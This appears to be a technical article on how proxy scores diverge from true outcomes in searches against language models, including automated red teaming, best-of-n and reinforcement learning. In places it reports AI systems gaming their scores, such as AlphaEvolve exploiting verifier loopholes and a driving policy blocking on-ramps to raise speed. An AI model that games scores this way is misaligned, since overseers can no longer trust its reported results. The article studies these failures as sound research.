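# How proxy objectives diverge from outcomes in iterative adversarial search against language models

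## Proxies, outcomes and the search loop

In machine learning, an iterative search proposes candidates, scores them, keeps the best and repeats. A candidate may be an answer to a question, a prompt, a computer program or a whole model. The outcome (some papers write "true reward" or "gold reward") is what the searcher ultimately wants from a candidate. Measuring it usually takes a lot of work, such as reading an answer carefully or using a program for a month. So the search uses a proxy, a score that is easier to measure and stands in for the outcome at every step. A proxy can work well for a while, but then its score can keep rising while the outcome improves more slowly, levels off or gets worse. Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where the outcome was best.

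This old problem now appears in many new loops because language models can both write candidates and score them. A model that scores candidates is either a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, or a judge, which decides whether an answer meets some criterion.

### One loop, three forms

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) introduces the search loop with a simple problem from graph theory. The task is to join 50 points with as many links as possible without closing a ring of three or four links. The search starts from a random graph and repeatedly proposes a small change, such as adding or removing a link. It scores the result by counting the links and subtracting a penalty for each forbidden ring, and keeps the change if the score went up. It stops when no change helps. Even here the score is a proxy, because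 if the penalty is too low, the highest-scoring graph may be full of triangles.

Best-of-n is the simplest version of the search loop for language models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes it as drawing n answers independently from one model, giving each a proxy score and returning the answer with the highest score. Earlier answers don't affect later ones, so repeating the loop is the same as increasing n.

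A chain starts each step from the winner of the previous step. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that Georgiev and his co-authors used, works this way on programs. A language model rewrites some of the better-scoring programs, a fixed evaluator runs and scores each rewrite, and the high scorers are used in the next round. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, so strictly it runs many chains that mix. Unlike in best-of-n, a flaw that earned a good score at step 3 can still be there at step 300, with later changes built on top of it.

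Reinforcement learning changes the proposer itself. The model, called the "policy", writes answers, a reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same reward models. They observe that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, whereas each reinforcement-learning update modifies the policy produced by the previous update.

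In all three forms the search has a length: the number of candidates scored, or of steps taken.

### Searching for a model's failures

Adversarial prompt search uses the same loop to find inputs that make a language model misbehave. Developers run it as part of red teaming, the structured probing of a system for risks. People do this well but slowly. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explains that automated methods can produce many more examples of bad behaviour, which developers can then use to evaluate a model and train it to be safer. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an internal model built for this purpose, which sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI trained GPT‑5.6 on what GPT‑Red found.

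The searching model needs a score. In the 2024 work, OpenAI combined its moderation models' scores with rules about the specific bad answer and a bonus for attempts unlike earlier ones. The developer wants to know whether a person who read the target model's answer would agree that something had gone wrong. No automatic score can determine that, so all of these measures are proxies.

A proxy failure misleads the searcher rather than the target model. The score is high and the search records a success, but a reader who opens the answer finds little of substance. *The Goodhart Game* (John_Maxwell, 2019) distinguishes this kind of failure from an ordinary adversarial example, in which an opponent picks an input that a model handles badly. A proxy failure does not require an opponent, because the optimiser, in maximising the score, picks an input on which the score is wrong.

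Mathematics provides harmless examples of proxies diverging from outcomes without an attacker. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the verifier instead of solving the problem. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which used the same system in algebraic geometry, reports apparent perfect scores that were artefacts of a weak test suite or a defective scoring system.

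### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general rule is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

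Goodhart's law alone is too vague to predict anything. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

- *Regressional*: a high score selects for luck as well as for quality. The winner of an auction is probably a bidder who overestimated what the item was worth.
- *Extremal*: very high scores occur under conditions where the old relation between proxy and outcome no longer holds. A wind gauge misreads a storm stronger than its makers designed it for.
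- *Causal*: the searcher acts on the proxy by a route that bypasses the outcome. A teacher who alters the grades in the register has taught nobody anything.
- *Adversarial*: somebody with other aims learns what the proxy is and exploits it. When the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so the story goes, people bred cobras.

Regressional Goodhart is the only one that no choice of proxy avoids, short of a perfect one, and it is also the mildest. Suppose the proxy is the outcome $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. For a candidate with proxy score $\hat{x}$, the expected outcome, as Gao and colleagues derive it, is

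$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the outcome does, a candidate that scores 4 points above the mean has an outcome only 2 points above the mean, on average. The searcher should still take the highest scorer, because a candidate with a lower score would be worse on average.

Gao and colleagues use answer length as their extremal example for reward models. Longer answers may always have been better in the training data, so the reward model gives them higher scores, even when they are far longer than is useful. In their causal example, informative answers happen to be longer, so a search that selects for length makes answers longer without making them more informative.

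In adversarial prompt search, "adversarial" describes the searcher's purpose, whereas in Manheim and Garrabrant's "adversarial Goodhart" it refers to an agent that works against whoever relies on the proxy. Noise and extreme scores alone can make a search for a model's failures go wrong, even when the target model does nothing to encourage it. Gao and colleagues (2022) thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), classifies strategic manipulation of the judge as a separate level.

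### Less, no more, or worse

Discussions of Goodhart's law often conflate three results, which look the same to a searcher who watches only the proxy because its score rises in all of them. The outcome may improve by less than the proxy, as it does under plain regressional noise, so a longer search still helps. The outcome may level off, so further search raises only the score. Or the outcome may fall while the proxy rises, in which case each further step does harm.

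Majka and El-Mhamdi formalise these distinctions by what happens to the goal as the proxy score goes to its limit. In the "benign" case, the correlation between proxy and goal fades among the top scorers, but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the "weak" case, the goal stays bounded below its maximum. In the "strong" case, it falls to its minimum. These cases match the three results only roughly, because they describe endless optimisation and every real search stops.

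Independent, normally distributed noise cannot make the expected outcome fall, because in the formula above it always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues did see the outcome fall in their experiments, and they attributed this mainly to extremal Goodhart. That is a reasonable reading of their curves, though they did not isolate the cause.

The outcome can fall during a search and still end above where it started. If it starts at 0, climbs to 10 and drops to 6, the search has overoptimised but still gained 6 points. If it had dropped to −3, not searching would have been better. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reserve the term reward hacking for the second case, in which optimising the proxy leaves the outcome below what the policy achieved before optimisation. They set this threshold so that a mediocre result doesn't count as reward hacking. They also require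 that the proxy correlate with the outcome under ordinary behaviour. Otherwise, optimising the exact opposite of the goal could count as reward hacking.

One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow among human drivers. The outcome, or true reward, is total commuting time counted as a negative number, and the proxy is average speed. With human-like driving, the two rise together. A policy trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under human-like driving to about −57,380.

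Unbiased measurement error can do the same on a small scale. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth 10 dollars each, and the estimates of their value are typically off by 2 dollars; the other five lose 20 dollars each, and their estimates are typically off by 100. The highest estimate belongs to a losing action about nine times in ten, because the noisier estimates produce the largest numbers. Choosing at random would lose 5 dollars on average, while choosing the action with the highest estimate loses about 17. The reassuring formula no longer holds because the worse actions also have the noisier estimates, so the noise is not independent of the outcome.

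Many authors use "reward hacking" more loosely. Khalaf and colleagues apply it to any decline from the peak, wherever the curve ends, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses it for the rise and fall seen in best-of-n. An earlier definition, from Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, demands more of the proxy, which is unhackable only if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Hardly any proxies meet this condition. Laidlaw and colleagues read the result as leaving only rescaled copies of the true reward, and set their threshold at the starting policy partly for that reason. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same threshold in its proofs. Wang and colleagues also list "reward gaming", "specification gaming" and "goal misgeneralization" among the names for the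 same or closely related phenomena. From here on, "reward hacking" means an outcome below the starting point, unless a source's looser use is noted.

### The starting point, and the distance from it

That starting point is the reference policy, the distribution of behaviour before optimisation, on which the proxy was a fair guide. For a language model, it is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and before any optimisation against a reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the proxy is credible because of this distribution. Designers who write a score by hand have typical behaviour in mind, and a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers written by a policy of this kind. Nobody has checked the score on behaviour outside that distribution.

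So it helps to have a measure of how far a search has moved. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For a new policy $\pi$ and a reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)},$$

in units called nats. Take a model that can reply in only two ways, plainly or with flattery, and suppose the reference policy flatters 10% of the time. If the optimised policy flatters half the time, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or −0.29 + 0.80, which comes to about 0.51 nats. A policy that always flatters stands at ln 10, about 2.3 nats. One that has not changed stands at zero.

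Best-of-n moves the distribution in this sense without touching the model. If the proxy prefers flattery, best-of-7 returns a flattering reply whenever at least one of the seven draws is flattering, which happens 52% of the time. Where no two candidates tie on the proxy, the divergence depends on n alone, and Gao and colleagues use the formula $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. That gives 1.4 nats for 10 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. (Ties, as in the two-reply example, make the true figure smaller.)

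KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, but not in which direction. Changes that affect neither the proxy nor the outcome can still produce a large divergence, and a small, well-aimed change can alter the policy's behaviour considerably while adding little. Reinforcement learning also needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore found KL divergence a good measure of optimisation within a single method, but advise against using it to compare methods.

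## How a short-horizon score misleads a search

A proxy can be wrong because it leaves out what comes later. In searches against language models, this happens in two ways. A score with a short output horizon measures only the opening words of an answer, so it stays the same whether the rest is good or bad. A score with a short search horizon measures only the current version of a candidate, not what further edits could make of it. Many scores have both limits, which mislead a search in different ways.

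### Scoring only the opening words

A language model writes an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and each token depends on the ones before it. The probability of a good answer with a particular opening is therefore a product of two factors:

$$P(\text{good answer with this opening}) = P(\text{opening}) \times P(\text{good rest} \mid \text{opening}).$$

Suppose a mathematician wants a wording that makes a model write a correct proof of a lemma. Checking proofs is slow, so her search scores each wording by the probability that the answer begins "Here is the proof". With her original wording, 10% of answers begin this way, and 30% of those contain a correct proof. The other 90% of answers begin with an apology and contain no proof. The outcome is therefore three correct proofs per hundred answers (0.10 × 0.30).

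The search minimises a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the opening's probability. Written in terms of that loss, the outcome is

$$\text{outcome} = P(\text{good rest} \mid \text{opening}) \times e^{-\text{loss}}.$$

The loss cannot go below zero, so the outcome can never exceed the second factor, however long the search runs.

| Stage of the search | P(opening) | Loss | P(good rest given opening) | Outcome |
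|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| After the early edits | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.297 |
| More edits, rest unharmed | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.2997 |
| More edits, rest harmed | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The early edits raise the outcome almost tenfold, so the proxy is useful to her up to that point. After that, cutting the loss by another nine tenths adds fewer than three correct proofs per thousand answers. A drop in the second factor from 0.300 to 0.297 would cancel even that gain, and the loss would not reflect the drop. For instance, a wording might repeat the demand for the opening phrase several times and cut one of the lemma's assumptions to make room. The model would then begin exactly as required but fail to prove the lemma.

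If such edits lower the second factor to 0.20, the outcome falls by a third while the loss keeps improving. That is overoptimisation but not yet reward hacking, because 0.20 is still far better than the 0.03 she started with. The search would leave her worse off only if the second factor fell below about 0.03.

The loss doesn't constrain the second factor, which changes only as a side effect of the edits. Edits that make a request stranger seem more likely to hurt a proof than to help it.

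A horizon can also be a time limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a program that rewrites itself and accepts each new version that solves more benchmark tasks before a timeout. The true score counts tasks solved however long they take. The paper proves that the timed score can rise at every update while the true score falls. Over k updates, the timed score can go from 0 to k while the true score goes from 2k to k. For example, suppose a program solves 20 tasks, all too slowly to count, and each update makes one task fast enough but breaks another. After ten updates, the timed score has risen from 0 to 10 and the true score has fallen from 20 to 10. The proof establishes that this failure is possible even without an adversary, but it doesn't estimate how often it happens.

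### How much an opening settles

The mathematician's tenfold gain depends on the assumption that none of the answers that begin differently contains a proof. If 30% of those answers were also correct, then 30% of all answers would be correct both before and after the search, and the search would have changed only how answers begin.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in factual question answering. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, they made models start their answers with chosen tokens. In checks on Llama-3.1, a generic lead-in left accuracy unchanged. Across 16 open models, starting with the first token of the correct answer corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers at least two tokens long. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. So an opening helps when it carries information about the answer, and "Here is the proof" carries very little.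 In the example, it replaces an apology, so it would not help a model that was going to attempt the proof anyway.

In longer reasoning, the opening matters a good deal but does not determine the result. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 solutions to each of 60 competition problems and kept the problems that a model solved only some of the time. They cut each solution off after its first line of reasoning and had the model answer from that alone. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, final accuracy was 40% lower when this early answer was wrong, and the correlation between early and final correctness was 0.60.

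They also had models continue from a correct worked solution with the stated answer removed, or from the same text with the result altered by 1 or 10. The DeepSeek model finished correctly 94.8% of the time from the correct version and 28.5% from the altered one. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%, so it went wrong more than a quarter of the time even when given almost the whole correct solution.

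Several groups have asked a related question about reward models: how well does the score of an unfinished text predict the score of the finished one? Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, start from a simple model in which every token adds an independent, equally variable amount to the score. The correlation between the score after $\tau$ tokens and the score after all $L$ is then

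$$\rho = \sqrt{\tau / L}.$$

A partial score would have to cover 64% of the text to reach a correlation of 0.8 with the full score. A score based on the first four tokens of a 400-token proof would have a correlation of only 0.1.

In practice, early scores often predict final scores better than such a short opening would suggest, though the results vary widely. Cheshmi and colleagues found correlations above 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64, but they were predicting the score of a single reasoning step, which is much shorter than a whole solution. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the scores of the first 100 tokens and the full answer, partly because some answers were shorter than 100 tokens, which makes their two scores identical. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), the correlation on 50 prompts rose from 0.51 after the first block of text to 0.97 after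 the third. *TreeBoN* (2024) found barely any correlation between the scores of an answer's first third and the whole answer, and attributes this to the reward model having been trained only on complete answers.

These numbers are weaker support for opening-words scores than they seem. Each compares a reward model's early score with its own later score, so a high correlation may mean only that the score is largely fixed early on, whether or not it is accurate. The correlation also comes from ordinary answers, and it may not hold for the unusual answers that a search produces when it selects hard for good openings.

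### Scoring only the present candidate

A short horizon can mislead a search even when the score is perfect. Suppose the mathematician now checks every proof, so her loss is the negative logarithm of the true share of correct answers. She starts with 10% of answers correct and has two edits left. With the first, she can either limit the proof to three lines or ask the model to write out the definitions before it begins.

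| First edit | Loss now | Correct now | Correct after the best second edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a three-line proof | 1.61 | 20% | 22% |
| Ask for the definitions first | 1.90 | 15% | 40% |

Short proofs contain fewer mistakes, so the three-line limit has the lower loss and the search keeps it. But three lines leave no room for the checks that would catch the remaining mistakes, so later edits can't improve the result further. Writing out the definitions helps less at first, but it lets the next edit tell the model to check each line against them. Together, those two edits raise the share of correct proofs to 40%, while the search, which kept the three-line limit, ends at 22%.

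The quantity she should have compared is a candidate's value, meaning the best outcome reachable from it within the remaining budget. If $U(c)$ is the present outcome of candidate $c$, and $c'$ stands for any candidate one edit away, the value with $b$ edits left is

$$V_0(c) = U(c), \qquad V_b(c) = \max\Big(U(c),\ \max_{c'} V_{b-1}(c')\Big).$$

With one edit left, the three-line wording has a value of 22% and the definitions wording has a value of 40%. With no edits left, a wording's value equals its present outcome, so picking the best present score is always right at the last step but can be wrong at any earlier step.

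Loss and outcome always agree in this example. A search that accepts an edit only when an exact score improves cannot make the outcome worse, so a short search horizon on its own only makes the search stall. She misses an improvement of 18 percentage points, and the record of the run would not show it. For the outcome to fall, the score must also misjudge the current candidate, as an opening-words score does.

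The term "short-horizon bias" comes from work on tuning the learning rate, which sets how far a neural network's parameters move at each training step. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied automatic methods that choose the rate giving the lowest loss a limited number of steps ahead. These methods chose rates too small by several orders of magnitude, even with a horizon of 100 steps. A loss surface shaped like a long valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor illustrates why. Noise makes the parameters bounce between the sides. Smaller steps reduce the bouncing, which lowers the loss immediately, but they also slow progress along the floor, where most of the eventual improvement lies.

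In the simplified problem that Wu and his co-authors analysed, greedily choosing the best next step was optimal when either there was no noise or the surface curved equally in every direction. It failed when the problem was both noisy and steeper in some directions than in others, which they regard as the usual condition in neural-network training.

### Present scores and later gains

For searches over programs written by language models, the evidence comes mainly from coding agents that edit their own code. Because these edits are partly random, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, define an agent's value as the expected performance of the best agent in its line of descent when the budget runs out. On two coding benchmarks, the scores used by two earlier systems had correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 with the best result among each agent's actual descendants. An estimate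 that pooled the results of an agent's descendants had correlations of 0.51 to 0.87, depending on the benchmark and the weighting.

Even the low figures may overstate how well an agent's present score predicts the quality of its descendants. A search that favours high scorers gives them more descendants, and therefore more chances of a good one.

A strict keep-the-best rule can discard the ancestors of a search's best result. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), one of those earlier systems, kept an archive of agents and let weaker ones produce descendants too. In a run of 80 iterations, performance on a software-engineering benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. The line leading to the best agent included two versions that scored below their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A rule that discarded every child that scored below its parent would have ended this line at iteration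 4, though it might have found another good one. Some of the dip could also be noise, since the scores came from limited sets of tasks.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Beneath the Surface*. They formed four pools of four agents, had every agent produce three modified versions by the same procedure, and measured the average improvement over the parent. The highest-scoring agent in a pool never gave the largest improvement. The usual selection rules picked the most improvable agent 56% to 60% of the time on coding tasks, but only 9% and 18% of the time on customer-service-style banking tasks. A random choice would pick it 25% of the time.

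Improvement differs from value as defined above. An agent that starts at 70% and gains 2 points still ends up ahead of one that starts at 50% and gains 10. High scorers also have less room to improve, and some scored high partly by luck. So the comparison shows that present scores poorly predict further gains, which is a weaker claim than that they poorly predict where a search will end.

*TACS* (Xiao, 2026) reports that the loss in an adversarial prompt search kept falling after the success rate had levelled off. Xiao calls this reward hacking, although the success rate did not fall. The paper also found that looking ahead helped more than anchoring the choice of candidates to a reference. This is one small study, and an automatic judge decided what counted as success.

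### The case for a short horizon

Searchers use short-horizon scores because the outcome is often so rare that measuring it for every wording takes too much work. Suppose a correct proof appears once in a thousand answers. If the mathematician reads 100 answers for each wording, nine times in ten she will find no correct proof, and most wordings will tie at zero. To tell a success rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% with reasonable confidence, she would need to read about 12,000 answers per wording. But she can compute the probability of a fixed opening from the model without generating an answer, and this probability differs at least slightly between almost any two wordings. It is an imperfect signal, but it can lead her to a wording with a 10% success rate that she might never have found by counting proofs.

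Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this argument for reinforcement learning in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They show that training is slow whenever the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly, because small differences between scores give a weak training signal. Their lower bound on training time scales as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so with everything else equal, a thousandfold drop in variance makes the bound ten times larger.

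One experiment trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the true reward. One proxy ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them nearly equal scores. The policy improved more slowly with this proxy than with proxies that ranked only about two thirds of the policy's own answers correctly. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one imperfect proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect proxies and could start to fall.

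All of these proxies scored complete answers, so the experiment is better evidence for dense signals in general than for short horizons. The argument also doesn't apply to best-of-n, where only the ranking matters and, as Razin et al. show, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. A searcher using best-of-n may still want a proxy, but only to save money.

Short horizons save a lot of computation. Cheshmi and colleagues dropped unpromising reasoning steps after 32 to 128 tokens, which cut computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 with no loss of accuracy on mathematics problems. Liao and colleagues scored the first 512 tokens of 64 solutions, finished only the most promising ones and took a majority vote among their answers. This matched the accuracy of finishing all 64 with up to 70% less computation.

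Both methods use the early score only to filter openings that the model would have written anyway. The prompt and the model stay fixed, so the chance that a given opening leads to a good answer stays fixed too. In a search over prompts, that chance can change, because every edit that makes the opening more likely can also change what follows it.

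## Why the gap grows with search length

A short horizon is only one source of error in a proxy. Whatever the source, a search that selects high scores also selects candidates whose errors inflate their scores, and a longer search has more of these candidates to choose from.

### How selection divides between outcome and error

Let a candidate's proxy score be $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the outcome and $X$ is the error. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and normal with mean zero across the candidates the reference policy produces. If the search keeps a candidate with a high score $u$, how much of $u$ comes from $V$?

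The candidate could have any outcome $v$, provided its error is $u - v$. The probability density of that combination is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma_V^2} - \frac{(u-v)^2}{2\sigma_X^2}\right),$$

which peaks where $v/\sigma_V^2 = (u-v)/\sigma_X^2$. As a function of $v$ this is again a normal curve, so its peak is also its mean. That gives the formula for regressional Goodhart again, together with the error's share:

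$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = u\cdot\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[X \mid U=u] = u\cdot\frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}.$$

Outcome and error each contribute to the score in proportion to their variance. If the error's standard deviation is twice the outcome's, its variance is four times as large, so the error accounts for four fifths of every point of the score.

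For best-of-n, let $m_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ independent standard normal draws. The winner's proxy score averages $m_n\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}$, and the formula above splits this average between outcome and overstatement. If both variances are 1, each part averages $m_n/\sqrt{2}$, or about $0.71\,m_n$.

| n | Outcome under a perfect proxy ($m_n$) | Winner's proxy score | Winner's outcome | Overstatement |
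|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

Throughout the table, the outcome and the gap between score and outcome both grow with n. Because of the error, the outcome is 29% lower at every n than it would be with a perfect proxy. With a worse proxy, the gap makes up more of the score, but both still grow with n. If the error has three times the spread of the outcome, best-of-1,000 finds a candidate with an outcome of about 1.0, which the score overstates by about 9.2.

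In this model, the outcome and the gap both grow slowly because $m_n$ rises only about as fast as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The KL divergence of best-of-n is roughly $\ln n$, so both grow roughly with its square root.

### The optimizer's curse

The same effect occurs in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option is worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest case, all the options are equally good, so the highest estimate leads only because of error. It is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten, which equals $m_{10}$.

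*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that when estimates are unbiased, the average overestimate of the option with the highest estimate is at least zero. That option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The truly best option's overestimate averages zero, because its estimate is unbiased and played no part in singling it out. The proof needs no other assumption, so the errors need not be normal or independent.

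The expected disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation of the error apart, their 2006 paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22, and their 2007 correction raised it to 0.54. At that spacing, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time.

Shared errors also shrink the gap. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the winning estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always match, it is too high only half the time, and its average error is zero. So a judge that overrates every candidate by the same amount doesn't make the gap grow with n, because selection can favor overrated candidates only when errors differ between them.

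Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each estimate toward what the analyst expected beforehand, which halves every score in the table above. This corrects the forecast but doesn't change which candidate wins unless some candidates have noisier scores than others. Arbital adds that the analyst must estimate the prior and the noise levels, and that a wide enough search will find the flaws in those estimates.

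### Light and heavy tails

The optimizer's curse explains why the gap between proxy and outcome grows, but not why the outcome can get worse. One possible cause of the decline is an error distribution in which very large errors are too common.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a search as accepting only candidates whose score reaches a threshold $t$. When outcome and error are independent, the effect of raising $t$ on the accepted candidates' average outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

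If the threshold is 20, a mediocre candidate with an outcome of 0 needs an error of at least 20 to pass, while a better one with an outcome of 1 needs at least 19.

- If errors are standard normal, an error above 19 is about 300 million times as likely as one above 20. The better candidate has a huge advantage, and a higher threshold makes it larger.
- If errors are exponential, so that each extra unit makes them 2.7 times rarer, the better candidate is 2.7 times as likely to pass. That ratio is the same at every threshold.
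- If errors follow a power law in which the chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^3$, the better candidate is only 1.17 times as likely to pass. At a threshold of 200 the ratio is 1.015.

The accepted candidates keep getting better if the errors are normal, but eventually stop improving if the errors are exponential. If the errors follow a power law, the threshold eventually barely separates good candidates from mediocre ones, and the accepted candidates are on average no better than unselected ones.

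The argument for heavy tails also requires showing that almost no candidates pass because their outcomes are very good. If outcomes are standard normal and errors follow a power law, an error above 20 has a probability of 1 in 8,000, while an error above 10 together with an outcome above 10 has a probability of about 1 in $10^{26}$. Nearly all the candidates that pass therefore do so because of one enormous error. The full proof divides the possible outcomes into four ranges and bounds the contribution of each.

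Besides independence, the heavy-tailed theorem requires the outcome to have a finite mean and a tail lighter than the error's by more than a factor of $t$. The error must also be "subexponential", which roughly means that when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them accounts for nearly all of it. Under these conditions, $\mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t]$ returns to its no-search value, $\mathbb{E}[V]$, as $t$ grows. The light-tailed theorem assumes that the chance of an error above $t+1$ becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above $t$, and that the outcome has a finite mean and no upper limit. In that case, $\mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t]$ grows without limit. Kwa et al. call the return to baseline "catastrophic" and prove a related result for training with a KL penalty. The return to baseline is overoptimisation but not quite reward hacking, since the outcome doesn't fall below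 its starting value.

These results apply to infinitely high thresholds, so it matters how soon the effect appears. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536 and an error whose standard deviation was half that of the outcome. With normal errors, the outcome rose throughout this range. With heavy-tailed errors (lognormal or Student's t), it peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases and then declined. The correlation between proxy and outcome on ordinary candidates was about 0.89 in every case, so checking that correlation alone would not have shown which proxies would lead to a decline.

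### Errors that depend on the outcome

Kwa and colleagues also found that scores from two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. Yet Gao and colleagues had seen the outcome fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that their independence assumption fails in practice because answers with large errors tend to be bad. A review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a blog post that analyses the same model, similarly calls independence implausible, because the usual worry is a proxy that behaves differently in different domains.

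Their own counterexample shows how little dependence it takes. Outcomes are standard normal. Candidates with outcomes between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and the proxy scores all other candidates exactly. The error averages zero at every outcome and its tail is light, but almost every very high score now belongs to a middling candidate with a lucky error. The expected outcome tends to 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but among the middling candidates the better ones still need less luck, which pushes it to the top of their range.)

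*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes the case where answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose right answers have a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. With $k$ answers of each kind, the best right answer scores about $3 + m_k$ and the best wrong answer about $2m_k$.

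| Answers of each kind | Best right answer | Best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.54 | 3.08 |
| 100 | 5.51 | 5.02 |
| 1,000 | 6.24 | 6.48 |
| 10,000 | 6.85 | 7.70 |

The wrong answers overtake at about 450 of each kind, although every score is normal. Yano and colleagues give a formula for the turning point,

$$\ln n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}}}{\sigma_{\text{wrong}}-\sigma_{\text{right}}}\right)^2,$$

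where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of each kind of answer. This puts $n^\star$ at 90 here. The formula replaces $m_n$ with $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which is too large for searches of this size, so it indicates only a rough scale.

The usual test of a reward model gives it a right and a wrong answer and counts how often it scores the right one higher. Yano and colleagues prove that this rate determines whether going from one draw to two helps. The long-run result depends instead on the far ends of the two score distributions. The proxy in the table would score the right answer higher in 91% of pairs, yet a long enough search with it would almost always return a wrong answer. Conversely, a proxy that fails the pairwise test can hurt at first and help later if right answers have the longer upper tail.

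Dependence does not always cause a fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi let the outcome and the error be jointly normal with covariance $c$, and find that for a high threshold $t$

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U > t] \approx \frac{\sigma_V^2 + c}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2+2c}\;t.$$

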